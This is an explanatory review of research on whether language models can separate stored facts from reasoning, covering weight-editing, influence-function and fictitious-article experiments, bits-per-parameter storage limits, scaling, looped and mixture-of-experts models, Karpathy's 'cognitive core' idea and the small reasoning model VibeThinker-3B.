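Arithmetic may have suffered so much because the model had memorised common sums, as people memorise multiplication tables. Or the model may have general machinery for addition that looks flat on average because most texts never use it. Merullo and colleagues could not tell which. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026) favours the second explanation for a different model, Llama 3.1 8B. It describes a general-purpose addition module that places numbers on circles, so that adding is something like turning a dial. Researchers still disagree about how typical this is. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) also finds a geometric method, but cites earlier work in which individual neurons seemed to apply a collection of rules of thumb.

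The edit cut recall of who runs a given company by 78% but barely changed recall of common facts, such as a country's largest city. This fits the same explanation, because a fact that appears in thousands of documents affects the loss on all of them, so its directions are not flat. The method therefore separates widely used weights from rarely used ones, rather than reasoning from facts. Rare facts and exact sums rely more on the rarely used weights, while logic and very common facts rely more on the widely used ones.

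Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, the company's plain-language account, presents the work as a step towards answering Karpathy's question. It is only a small step, because the edited model kept most of its factual knowledge, retaining between 74% and 86% of its original score across the closed-book tests. The results show that logic can survive the loss of some facts, mostly obscure ones, but nobody has seen how this model would perform with hardly any facts.

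Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) later tested the curvature idea independently in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, using networks small enough for a more exact calculation. They trained an image classifier on ordinary pictures plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, which it could only memorise. When they kept only about 45 directions in the first layer, the classifier retained nearly all its accuracy on real pictures but got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. In the last layer, no number of directions separated the two. When they used wrongly labelled pictures instead of noise, the separation was clearer if they measured curvature only on correctly labelled pictures. The effect is therefore real, but it depends on the layer and the data, and a failure to separate facts from reasoning in one layer is weak evidence about the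 others.

### Which documents an answer draws on

Another way to compare facts with reasoning is to trace each back to the training data. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much each training document contributed to a given answer from two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The direct method is to remove the document, retrain the model and see how the probability of the answer changes. Since that would take millions of training runs, the study used influence functions, which estimate the change from the model's gradients and the curvature of its loss.

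They scored 5 million documents against 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each model. A typical factual question was which mountain is the tallest in the world. The reasoning questions were simple mathematics, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving a linear equation.

The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For the reasoning questions, it appeared twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. A lack of answers in the documents doesn't explain this, since for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions the team found results of intermediate steps in documents outside the top 500.

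Documents that showed how to do the calculation did rank highly. For the larger model, each of the 20 slope questions had at least one document in its top 100 that gave the method in code or mathematics. One was a JavaScript function that computes (*y*₂ − *y*₁) / (*x*₂ − *x*₁) as part of finding the equation of a line. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers, whereas a document's influence on one factual question usually didn't predict its influence on another.

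This also bears on the sheep problem. If models did arithmetic mainly by remembering sums, a document containing "7 − 4 = 3" should have had a large influence on the answer to (7 − 4) × 7. No such document ranked near the top, which suggests that Cohere's models had learned a procedure. That fits the idea of general but rarely used machinery better than that of a memorised table.

The 5 million documents were a small sample of the training data and may have missed the most influential ones. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely because the highly ranked documents were so clearly relevant. They also studied only pretraining, and only mathematics that the models could already do at least 80% of the time. The result is still good evidence that reasoning draws on methods more than on stored answers. Methods are not facts in the narrow sense, so the result supports the view that a model could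 reason without remembering most facts. It doesn't show that anyone could write a body of text that taught the methods and left out the facts.

### The same questions with invented facts

If reasoning depends on familiar facts, it should get worse when those facts change and the logic stays the same. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemoReason*, using the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme. They wrote 12 questions for each article, then made ten fictitious versions of it by replacing the real names, dates and numbers with invented ones. Rules kept each version coherent. For example, if an article gave 14 casualties, of whom 9 were injured and 5 died, the new numbers also had to add up.

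All nine models tested did worse on the fictitious versions, with overall accuracy falling by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the nine, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, which means it made 78% more errors. Every model dropped further, by 6.5 to 8.1 points, on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the invented details. The largest drop was 15.7 points, by a small model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, on questions that needed inference other than arithmetic or working with dates.

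Models don't seem to be skipping the reasoning and recalling the real answer, which would be the obvious explanation. If they were, their mistakes on the fictitious versions should often match the real-world answer, but only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions did. Memory could still help less directly. When a model works out a date for the real Apollo programme, memorised facts may help it detect an error. It has no such check for an invented programme, and the mistakes it misses there needn't match the real-world answer.

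Some of the drop probably has nothing to do with reasoning, because all nine models also did worse on questions that only required finding a changed detail stated in the text. GPT-OSS-120B dropped 7.8 points on those questions and 8.0 on the reasoning ones. Unfamiliar names may make a document harder to read accurately.

Stored facts can also reduce accuracy. When Tighidet and colleagues replaced a growing share of the details in articles with fictitious ones, accuracy fell until about half were fictitious and then partly recovered. A half-real article contradicts facts the model has stored about people and places it still recognises, and this seems to reduce accuracy more than an entirely fictitious article does.

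On balance, knowing the specific facts raises scores by a few points, and a strong model still answers more than nine questions in ten correctly without them. But the experiment changes only specific facts, and the fictitious articles still rely on general knowledge. To follow one about an invented space programme, a model needs to know what a rocket is, that a crew consists of people and that a launch comes before a landing.

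### An attempt to erase facts and keep the logic

Peng, Fang and Sun (2026), in *Digital Metabolism*, tried something closer to Karpathy's proposal. They tested whether forgetting facts might free a model to reason better, using the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B. They chose 15 facts about which country a city is in. They used a small classifier to try to read each fact from the model's internal state at one layer, while training the model to make the classifier fail. Training also penalised the model for giving the right country from memory, rewarded it for giving the right country when a passage supplied it, and kept its other outputs close to the original's.

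The erasure worked. Without a passage, the model went from naming every country correctly to naming none, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 6.7%, the one in 15 expected from guessing. The model still got every answer right when given a passage.

The claim about reasoning has much less evidence behind it. Peng and colleagues gave the edited model school word problems and noticed that it now set out its working under headings such as "Step 1". They report no accuracy score. In the two examples they print, the original model gets both answers right, and the excerpts from the edited model end before the answer. The headings may also be a side effect of training. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the training term that kept the edited model's outputs close to the original's could have made it wordier.

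Even a real improvement would have been hard to interpret. Fifteen facts take up a negligible part of half a billion parameters, so erasing them can't have freed much room. And a simple classifier's failure at one layer doesn't prove that the facts are gone, because they could remain in another layer or in a form it can't detect. The experiment shows that it is possible to suppress a handful of chosen facts in a small model without stopping it from reading a passage, but leaves open whether this helps or harms reasoning.

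### Separate parts or a continuum?

Some researchers think facts and reasoning occupy different parts of the network. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) places knowledge mainly in the lower layers and reasoning in the higher ones. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025), Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues report that disabling the components of Qwen2.5-7B most active during recall cut factual accuracy by 15% and reasoning by 2%. Disabling those most active during reasoning cut reasoning by 14% and recall by 3%.

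That is the pattern we would expect if facts and reasoning were stored separately, but the test had only 30 questions of each type, so a 15% drop is about four or five questions. The layer results also fit the theory rather poorly. Only three layers were consistently specialised for reasoning, and two of them were layers 1 and 2, near the bottom of the stack, where facts should be stored according to the theory.

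Such patterns can easily mislead, as a larger comparison from November 2026 shows. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the internal activity of the same Qwen model on 24 benchmarks, some mostly about knowledge and others mostly about reasoning. The lower layers behaved quite differently from one benchmark to another, but adding the word "Answer:" to the end of every question shrank these differences and changed the order of the benchmarks. Much of the apparent difference between tasks came from how the questions ended. With or without the extra word, the lower layers showed no significant difference between knowledge and reasoning tasks.

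Wang and colleagues did find one difference in three models, including Qwen. Before a model had written anything, a simple classifier could often identify the correct answer to a science question from the model's internal state. For logic and mathematics questions, the classifier usually did little better than always choosing the most common option. This makes sense if a model can look up a fact in one pass but needs several steps to reach a conclusion. The same weights could then serve both kinds of question, with the model using its layers differently for each.

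There is also evidence against a single store of facts that someone could remove. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, looked for the neurons and attention heads that a model needs to recall a fact in one type of question. For facts about countries' official languages, disabling a small set of them cut accuracy on that type of question by 29% to 89%, while accuracy on the same facts in other types of question changed by at most 8%. A model can thus lose a fact on an open question and still get it right on a multiple-choice test. When a model could reason step by step, it recovered most of the lost answers, partly by using the weights it used for the other types of question.

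The continuum fits these results better than two separate parts do. At one end are passages that the model can recite and obscure facts that few texts mention. At the other are skills that nearly every text calls for, along with facts so common that they behave in much the same way. Arithmetic is close to the first end even though it is a kind of reasoning. Fartale and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since tasks at opposite ends would rely on partly different weights. For anyone hoping to build a cognitive core by editing a finished model, this means that rare facts are fairly cheap to remove, and that the cost to reasoning is likely to rise as the cuts reach more common knowledge. (Some designs avoid the problem by storing facts elsewhere from the start.)

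### Learning from facts and remembering them

All of these edits start with a model that has already learned to reason. They can show that it no longer needs certain facts, but not that it could have learned to reason without them. A chess player may forget every game they studied and still play well, but that doesn't mean the studying was unnecessary. Editing may also fail to remove memorised text completely. Merullo and colleagues warn that the text may resurface if someone trains the edited model further.

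A model might need to see facts during training, as examples from which it learns to reason, or it might need to keep them afterward because it uses them whenever it reasons. Deleting weights from a trained model tests only whether it needs to keep the facts.

A small experiment by Bernstein and colleagues shows that facts and reasoning can be separated inside a model. They trained three-block transformers to work out a hidden rule from examples in the prompt, using a limited set of rules for training. The models needed these rules to learn the general skill, and at first they got better at rules they had never seen, but they then got worse as they memorised the training set. Removing low-curvature directions from the feed-forward part of the second block restored about half of the lost ability but made the models worse at the memorised rules.

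Those rules were artificial, and facts about the world may not work the same way in a language model. A direct test would train two models from scratch on texts with the same arguments and procedures. The first model's texts would keep their real facts, while the second's would have names, dates and figures that changed each time they appeared, leaving nothing stable to memorise. If both models then reasoned equally well about documents that supplied every fact they needed, stored facts would not have been necessary for learning to reason. If the second model reasoned much worse, a developer could still remove facts after training, but the model would have to learn them first.

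## How much of a model's size do facts take up?

How much a developer could shrink a model by removing facts depends on how much of the model they occupy. Experiments on small networks suggest that a transformer can store at most about two to four bits of information per parameter, but this limit does not establish what share of a real model's parameters stores facts. Better evidence comes from experiments that change a model's size or shape and test facts and reasoning separately. Factual recall depends more on the number of parameters than reasoning does, but larger models also learn some rare skills that smaller ones miss.

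### Measuring storage in bits

Researchers measure a model's capacity by training it on made-up data whose information content they can calculate. Ordinary text is a poor test because nobody knows how much information an encyclopedia contains or how much of it a model could have guessed.

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measures how much factual knowledge a model stores by training it on biographies of invented people. Each person has a random name, gender, birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer, which sentence templates turn into a short biography. There are 300 possible universities, so specifying one takes log₂ 300, or 8.2 bits. All the attributes together take 47.6 bits per person. If the trained model gives the correct answer a probability of *p*, it is missing −log₂ *p* bits. For example, a model that gives the right university a probability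 of one half is missing 1 bit, so it has learned 7.2 of the 8.2. The model's capacity is the total number of bits it has learned about all the people, divided by its number of parameters.

The researchers trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on facts about up to 10 million people. When each fact came up 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. In a set of 10 million people, names add about 4 bits per person, bringing the total to 516 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model needs roughly 260 million parameters to store that much. The models could also use the stored facts, for instance to answer direct questions about someone's birthday.

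When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the network's design hardly affected how much a model stored. Even models without feed-forward layers stored about 2 bits per parameter, so attention layers can hold facts too. The number of exposures mattered more, and at 100 per fact, storage fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorisation by training models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a list of 2,048, which makes 11 bits per token and 704 per string. Because the strings have no pattern, a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The team trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on increasingly large sets of strings, and the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stopped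 at about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 36,000 strings. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits memorised per parameter.

Part of the gap between 2 and 3.6 probably comes from what each team counted. Allen-Zhu and Li count only names and attributes, although their models also have to learn the surrounding sentences and how to link a name to a birthday in any wording. Morris and colleagues count every token. They also repeated each string far more often in training. A million training steps with 2,048 strings each would show every string in a set of 36,000 more than 50,000 times. Neither study separates these causes, but a factor of two is small compared with the range of model sizes in use.

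### From bits to gigabytes

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 3 billion parameters can store 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. That is enough for about 125 million of the invented people.

| Parameters | At 2 bits each | At 3.6 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.75 GB | 1.35 GB |
| 70 billion | 17.5 GB | 31.5 GB |
| 1 trillion | 250 GB | 450 GB |

The larger figures extrapolate far beyond the models tested. They also assume that a model has nothing else to learn and sees each fact many times in training. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, and models saw each useful fact 100 times, they stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. With a marker at the start of every useful text, similar to a web address identifying a page's source, they stored about half as much. A real model may therefore hold far fewer facts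 than its size allows.

Still, Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model can store all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. They guessed how much knowledge the textbooks contain, but their estimate suggests that a trillion-parameter model has room for a great deal of obscure material.

The training text is much larger still. At 2 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model can store 140 billion bits, which is 0.009 bits per token for 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it is 0.017 bits per token. The best base model on OpenAI's record, with a loss of 0.76, leaves about 1.1 bits of each token of code unpredicted. If the training text left as much to memorise per token, the weights could store roughly 1% of it.

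A model can therefore keep only what recurs, such as a grammatical rule, a method or a fact that thousands of pages repeat. When Morris and colleagues trained small models on real text, the models first memorised individual passages, and started to do better on unseen text only once the training set held more information than they could store. One explanation is that a model without room for every passage has to find patterns that the passages share. The trillions of tokens used to train large models hold far more information than those models can store.

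*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) measured factual recall in real models with up to 1,400 questions, ranging in difficulty from common knowledge to details such as the founding years of little-known institutions. Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. This fit lets researchers estimate a closed model's size from the facts it recalls, but only to within a factor of about three.

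Among models of the same size, accuracy rose by only about 1.6 percentage points a year, which Li could not distinguish from no change. Earlier research found that the number of parameters needed for a given score on general benchmarks halves about every 3.5 months. If facts had become easier to store at that rate, Li's accuracy figures would have risen by about 15 points a year. Li concludes that better training can fit skills, but not facts, into fewer parameters, because no method can work out an arbitrary fact, such as a founding date, from other knowledge.

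The line is straight partly because Li dropped any question that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong. That filter is less likely to have hidden progress over time. The comparison with general benchmarks has its own weakness, because labs can train small models specifically to do well on familiar tests.

### More parameters for facts, more data for code

A lab with a fixed training budget can build a larger model or train a smaller one on more text. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, tested whether the best choice is the same for every skill. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so

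budget ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

With 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, a lab can train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one with 200 million parameters on 5 billion. Roberts and colleagues trained models of many sizes, from 40 million to 8 billion parameters, at nine budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations. For each budget and test, they fitted a curve to the models' losses on the correct answers and took the model size at its lowest point as the best.

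The researchers used nine datasets of factual questions, which the models had to answer from memory, and ten datasets of code. To avoid mistaking noise for a pattern, they formed their hypothesis on nine of the 19 datasets and tested it on the other ten. For every factual dataset, the best model had more parameters than the best model for predicting general text, while for every code dataset it had fewer parameters and was trained on more data.

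The training text might have explained this, because 58% of it was rich in facts and only 20% was code. Roberts and colleagues therefore varied the share of fact-rich text from 22% to 85%, and the share of code from 11% to over 80%. The best model size for code rose with the share of code, and the best size for factual questions rose with the share of fact-rich text. But at equal shares, factual questions still needed more parameters than code, and their best size grew faster as the share rose. Roberts and colleagues suggest that facts are harder to compress. For example, a model can apply one rule about closing brackets to every program, but it has to learn the date of each battle separately.

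The researchers used code as a stand-in for reasoning because reasoning is hard to define, but other kinds of reasoning may scale differently. A model can also get better at predicting code by learning the names of common functions, which are closer to facts. The compute budgets are small by current standards. The largest is about 30,000 times smaller than 10²⁶ operations, the level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under, and the researchers had enough compute to vary the training mix only at the smallest budget.

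The effect is also modest. With the original mix, at the smallest budget, the best model size for predicting web text was more than 30% above the best size for predicting code. At the three largest budgets, it was more than 10% above. If extra parameters were useful almost only for facts, the best model for code should have been far smaller than it was.

### Extra experts and repeated layers

In an ordinary transformer, adding parameters also adds computation per token, so it is hard to tell which one helps. Mixture-of-experts models add mostly parameters, while looped models add only computation.

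In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) trained standard models and mixtures of experts to memorise a phone book of up to 3 million random names and numbers. The largest book a model could recall with 90% accuracy depended on its total parameters, even when it used only 2 of its 64 experts for each token. One mixture with 42 million active parameters beat a standard model ten times that size. Allen-Zhu and Li found much the same in their experiments with biographies. A model with 32 experts used under 9% of its parameters at a time, yet a standard model with the same total stored only 1.3 times as much.

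The second task was to find the shortest path between two points in a network of 50. Extra experts helped little, but widening the whole model, which lengthens its vectors, helped consistently. Jelassi and colleagues prove a version of this for one-layer models deciding whether a two-step path exists. Attention gathers information about the network's links and passes it on in a vector of fixed length. If that vector is too short to hold what the answer depends on, no number of experts can recover the missing information.

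They then trained models on about 65 billion tokens of general text or mathematics. Accuracy on questions about world knowledge again rose with total parameters. In mathematics and common-sense reasoning, mixtures of experts did worse than standard models with the same total number of parameters, and the number of active parameters mattered more. Adding experts didn't harm reasoning, but the benefit levelled off. These results are compatible with the success of today's large mixtures, which also have many active parameters.

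In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced a family of looped models called Ouro. In separate tests, they repeated the invented-biography experiment on models with 1 million to 40 million parameters, running the layers either once or four times. Both versions stored about 2 bits per parameter, so repeating the layers added no room for facts.

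It did make models much better at using what they had stored. One test asked for the result of nested arithmetic modulo 23, where only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts. For example, 5 × 7 + 4 is 39, which leaves 16. The models had to answer at once, without writing out any steps. These are the results on expressions of 24 operations:

| Layers | Run once | Run repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5% | 78.0% (6 times) |
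| 3 | 11.0% | 92.2% (4 times) |
| 6 | 20.0% | 35.1% (2 times) |
| 12 | 34.8% | Not tested |

All the looped models in the table do as much computation as the 12-layer model but store only between a sixth and half as many layers. Two of them beat it by a wide margin, so looping must help in some way other than adding computation. Zhu and colleagues suspect that sharing layers makes a repeated procedure easier to learn, because the model doesn't have to learn it separately at each depth. In theory, looping also lets a transformer carry out longer calculations. Looped models needed fewer examples to learn to chain facts together, as in naming the teacher of someone's instructor.

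The full-sized Ouro models fit this pattern. The one with 1.4 billion parameters scored 82.4% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 59.6% for Qwen3's 4-billion-parameter base model. On MMLU, a broad exam that relies more on knowledge, it scored 67% and the Qwen model 73%. The two models were trained on different data, and Ouro's later training included a lot of mathematics, so its lead in mathematics can't all be attributed to looping. The small experiments are stronger evidence because the two versions they compared differed only in how many times they ran their layers.

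### Rare skills in larger models

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that a small model trained on a broad mix of text will miss some rare or complex skills however long the training lasts, even if its network is capable of them. This is a reason for caution about building a small model that reasons well, although the evidence so far looks encouraging.

Their starting point is a standard scaling law:

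loss = *L*₀ + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of data, and the other symbols are constants. Unlimited data removes the last term, but only a bigger model shrinks the middle one. A larger model can therefore learn something that a smaller one never will. The formula doesn't show what that is, so Huang and colleagues studied simple networks that had to learn 32 tasks at once.

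Each task in this set-up consists of several features, and learning a feature reduces the loss by an amount that depends on how important it is and how often the task comes up. Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and that the features of each task have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Learning the common task's first five features then reduces the loss by 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, while learning the rare task's first feature reduces it by 0.05. A model with room for only four features will learn four from the common task, so it needs room for a fifth to learn anything about the rare one.

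The competition also happens during training. When a rare example appears, training adjusts the weights to fit it. A small model still makes large errors on common tasks, so the next few thousand common examples undo most of that adjustment, and the model has to learn the rare skill again almost from scratch. A large model has already eliminated most of its errors on common tasks, so common examples change its weights only slightly, and it retains what it learned from one rare example until the next appears.

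To test this, Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 training steps and then presented all the missed examples together, which kept the task's overall frequency the same. Small networks learned some of the task from each batch but forgot it before the next, while large networks retained enough to keep improving.

The researchers then looked for the same effect in language models. They trained versions of OLMo with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted two invented tasks into this text, both using 100 randomly chosen tokens. In one, the tokens have a hidden order, and the model has to compare two of them. The other is modular addition. The researchers kept half of each task's 10,000 possible questions for testing, so a model had to learn the underlying structure to do well. The frequency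 of task examples ranged from about 1,000 in every training batch to one every ten batches.

Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones, and also did well on the unseen questions. Only the larger models learned modular addition, and only when it appeared often. Longer gaps between examples made learning worse even when the total number of examples stayed the same. The researchers also compared the changes that ordinary text makes to the relevant neurons with the changes the comparison task needs. These were almost unrelated in the 1-billion-parameter model but often conflicted in the 20-million-parameter model.

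The small models failed because training kept devoting their weights to more common material. They had enough raw capacity, since recording the order of 100 tokens takes about 525 bits and even the 4-million-parameter model can store about 8 million bits at 2 bits per parameter.

Size therefore does more than store facts, at least for models that learn from a broad mix of text. It also helps a model remember rare examples long enough to find the rule behind them, so memory can support learning to reason. This is compatible with Morris and colleagues' finding that models start to generalise when they run out of room for individual passages. Running out of room forces a model to learn patterns, but it will favour the most common ones.

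It is less clear how much this matters in practice. The invented tasks are tiny, and comparing two arbitrary symbols is not advanced reasoning. Huang and colleagues didn't test models above 4 billion parameters or small models trained for far longer than usual. They also suggest making the rare skill more common in the training data, which is cheaper than training a bigger model. Post-training can do this by concentrating on mathematics or code, and VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, shows how well this can work.

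Leaving facts out of the training text might also free room for rare skills. The experiments don't show whether it would, because the rare tasks in the OLMo models competed with ordinary text as a whole, which includes grammar, style and common skills as well as facts.

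## Can a small model that knows little reason as well as a large one?

A small model can nearly match a large one on contest problems with checkable answers. In June 2026 the Chinese company Sina Weibo released VibeThinker-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that matched models more than 200 times its size on a mathematics competition for school students. But it fell well behind the best of them on harder programming problems, and it was unremarkable at logic puzzles in a small outside test. It also contains a fair amount of scientific knowledge, so it only partly tests whether a model can reason without factual knowledge.

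### Karpathy's small core

Karpathy explained his "cognitive core" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He thinks pretraining does two unrelated things. A model picks up knowledge, and it also becomes intelligent, because learning to continue the patterns in text builds machinery that can pick up new patterns from a prompt. He wants to keep the machinery and remove much of the knowledge, because he suspects that models rely on it too much and so do badly on tasks unlike anything on the internet.

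Karpathy's main analogy is with human forgetting. A model can recite a random string after training on it once or twice, which no person could do after one reading. He sees poor memory as an advantage, because people who can't retain the details have to learn whatever generalises. Experiments by Morris and colleagues give this some support, since their small models began to do better on unseen text only once they had run out of room to memorise.

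Karpathy also compares the facts in a model's weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the text in its context window to working memory. A model asked about a book will often give a roughly correct answer, but it does much better when the relevant chapter is in its context window. Patel quantified this difference for Meta's Llama 3 70B. Its weights take up about 0.07 bits per token of training text, while the model stores about 320 kilobytes per token in its context window, or 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage space rather than useful information, but they help explain why Karpathy would rather have a model look facts up.

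Karpathy guessed that a core could be very good with only a billion parameters, though in an earlier post, quoted in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*, he said a few billion. He thinks that in 20 years a person could have a productive conversation with a model of that size, which would detect when it lacked a fact and look it up.

Karpathy thinks today's models are much larger because their training text is so bad. He says a random document from a pretraining set is more likely to be stock tickers or junk than a newspaper article, and a model needs a lot of parameters to compress it all. Better text would allow a smaller model. In a July 2024 post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Karpathy wrote that examples of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data. He argued that models have to get larger before they can get smaller, because large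 models are needed to rewrite the data. He also expects developers to make the core by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a better one.

Patel thought a billion parameters was too many. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with about 20 billion, was already far better than the original GPT-4, which Patel put at over a trillion, so ten more years of such progress might shrink the core to tens of millions. Karpathy offered no calculation in reply, but he felt that anything interesting needs at least a billion parameters. He conceded that the core needs some knowledge, because a model that had to look everything up couldn't reason internally, but he wants to remove the esoteric material.

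Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a similar ideal in June 2025. Windows Central's *In Sam Altman's world, the perfect AI* quotes him imagining "a very tiny model that has superhuman reasoning capabilities", with a trillion tokens of context and access to every possible tool. He added that OpenAI wasn't about to release such a model. A trillion tokens is a million times the context window of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and about a fifteenth of the text that Meta used to train Llama 3. With full attention, a window a million times longer needs a trillion times as many comparisons between tokens, so the context window might be harder to build than the tiny model.

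### Are facts unnecessary, or harmful?

Karpathy claims that a model doesn't need most of its factual knowledge to reason well, and that this knowledge makes its reasoning worse. The two claims need different evidence. If a small model that knows little reasoned as well as a large one, that would support the first claim but would not show that facts do harm. To show harm, someone would have to take facts out of a model, or keep them out of its training, and find that its reasoning improved.

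Stored facts can also add computation without making a model's answers worse. In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke asks why a model looking for the most important email in an inbox should run computations on the weights that store the order of the Kings of England. Avoiding that computation is a good reason to want a smaller model, even if the extra facts don't affect the answer.

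There is little evidence that memorized knowledge harms reasoning. *VeRA* (2026) tested 16 models on competition problems and on newly generated variants of them. All 16 did worse on the variants of 2024 AIME problems, by an average of 14.2 percentage points. The average drop was 7.1 points for the 2025 AIME and only about 1 point for another set, Beyond-AIME. If the variants were just harder, the drops should have been more even, so the models had probably seen some of the older problems or their solutions. Karpathy is therefore right that models rely on memory, which raised their scores on the old problems, but the comparison doesn't suggest that it lowered their scores on the new ones.

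Other evidence is no stronger. Tighidet and colleagues found that models did worse when articles contradicted some of the facts they had stored, but slightly better when all the facts were familiar. Peng and colleagues tried to free up reasoning by erasing 15 facts, but their attempt produced no accuracy score. Whatever harm stored facts do, they didn't prevent GPT-6.2 Astra from solving 95.8% of the unfamiliar puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, and nothing suggests that OpenAI had stripped it of facts first.

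### How VibeThinker-3B learned to reason

*VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of the claim that facts are unnecessary. It examines how well a model with 3 billion parameters can do on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The researchers took Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, which Alibaba had already pretrained, and put all their effort into post-training.

The team collected mathematics problems with known answers and programming problems with reliable tests, and rewrote them into many new problems. Stronger models, called "teachers", answered each new problem several times, and the team treated the majority answer as correct. The teachers also wrote out full solutions. The team kept several different solutions to the same problem so that the small model would learn more than one approach. They discarded solutions with wrong answers, programs that failed their tests, and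 problems that overlapped with the evaluation sets.

VibeThinker-3B learned to imitate these solutions in two rounds. The first used the whole collection, which also included science questions and ordinary conversation. The second used only solutions of at least 5,000 tokens to problems that the team's earlier model, VibeThinker-1.5B, had failed in at least six of eight attempts.

Reinforcement learning came next, on mathematics, then programming, then science. The model tried each problem several times, and training gave most weight to problems that it solved about half the time:

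weight = exp(−γ *D*)

Here *D* measures how far the model's success rate on the problem is from one half, and γ sets how quickly the weight falls as *D* grows. The model has nothing left to learn from a problem it always solves, and if it never solves a problem, there is no success to reinforce.

After the model learned to solve the mathematics problems, a further stage taught it to solve them in fewer tokens. Suppose it gives two correct answers to a problem, one 10,000 tokens long and the other 20,000. Both would ordinarily get a reward of 1, but in this stage the shorter one gets 1.2 and the longer one 0.8. Wrong answers still get nothing.

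The team then gathered correct solutions from the versions of the model produced by each stage and trained a single model on them, favouring solutions to which this model still assigned low probability. A last round of reinforcement learning trained it to follow instructions about things like format and length.

### How it compares

Here are some of the scores that Xu and colleagues report, in per cent:

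| Model | Parameters | AIME26 (school mathematics) | IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | OJBench (harder programming) | GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 76.4 | 80.2 | 38.6 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 48.7 | 62.0 | 23.5 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 78.3 | 80.8 | 48.4 | 82.4 |
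| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 81.8 | 85.0 | 54.7 | 87.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Undisclosed | 91.7 | 83.1 | 87.4 | 58.8 | 91.9 |

VibeThinker-3B also beat OpenAI's o3 on both programming tests and three of the four mathematics tests for which Xu and colleagues give o3's score. o3 was one of the strongest reasoning models when OpenAI released it 14 months earlier.

The team also tested VibeThinker-3B on 32 new problems from eight LeetCode programming contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026. Training had finished by then, according to The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well*. The model made four attempts at each problem and passed 123 of the 128, compared with 128 for GPT-5.3-Codex, 122 for GPT-5.2 and 111 for Claude Opus 4.6.

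Extra computation raised the mathematics scores further, so longer running time can partly make up for the model's small size. For each problem, the model wrote 32 solutions, picked out five important claims in each and tried to refute them. A solution's vote was the share of its claims that survived, raised to the fifth power, so a solution with one refuted claim had about a third of a vote. This raised the AIME26 score from 94.3% to 97.1% and the IMO-AnswerBench score from 76.4% to 80.6%. Not counting the checking, 32 solutions from a 3-billion-parameter model take about as much computation as one solution of the same length from a model with 96 billion active parameters.

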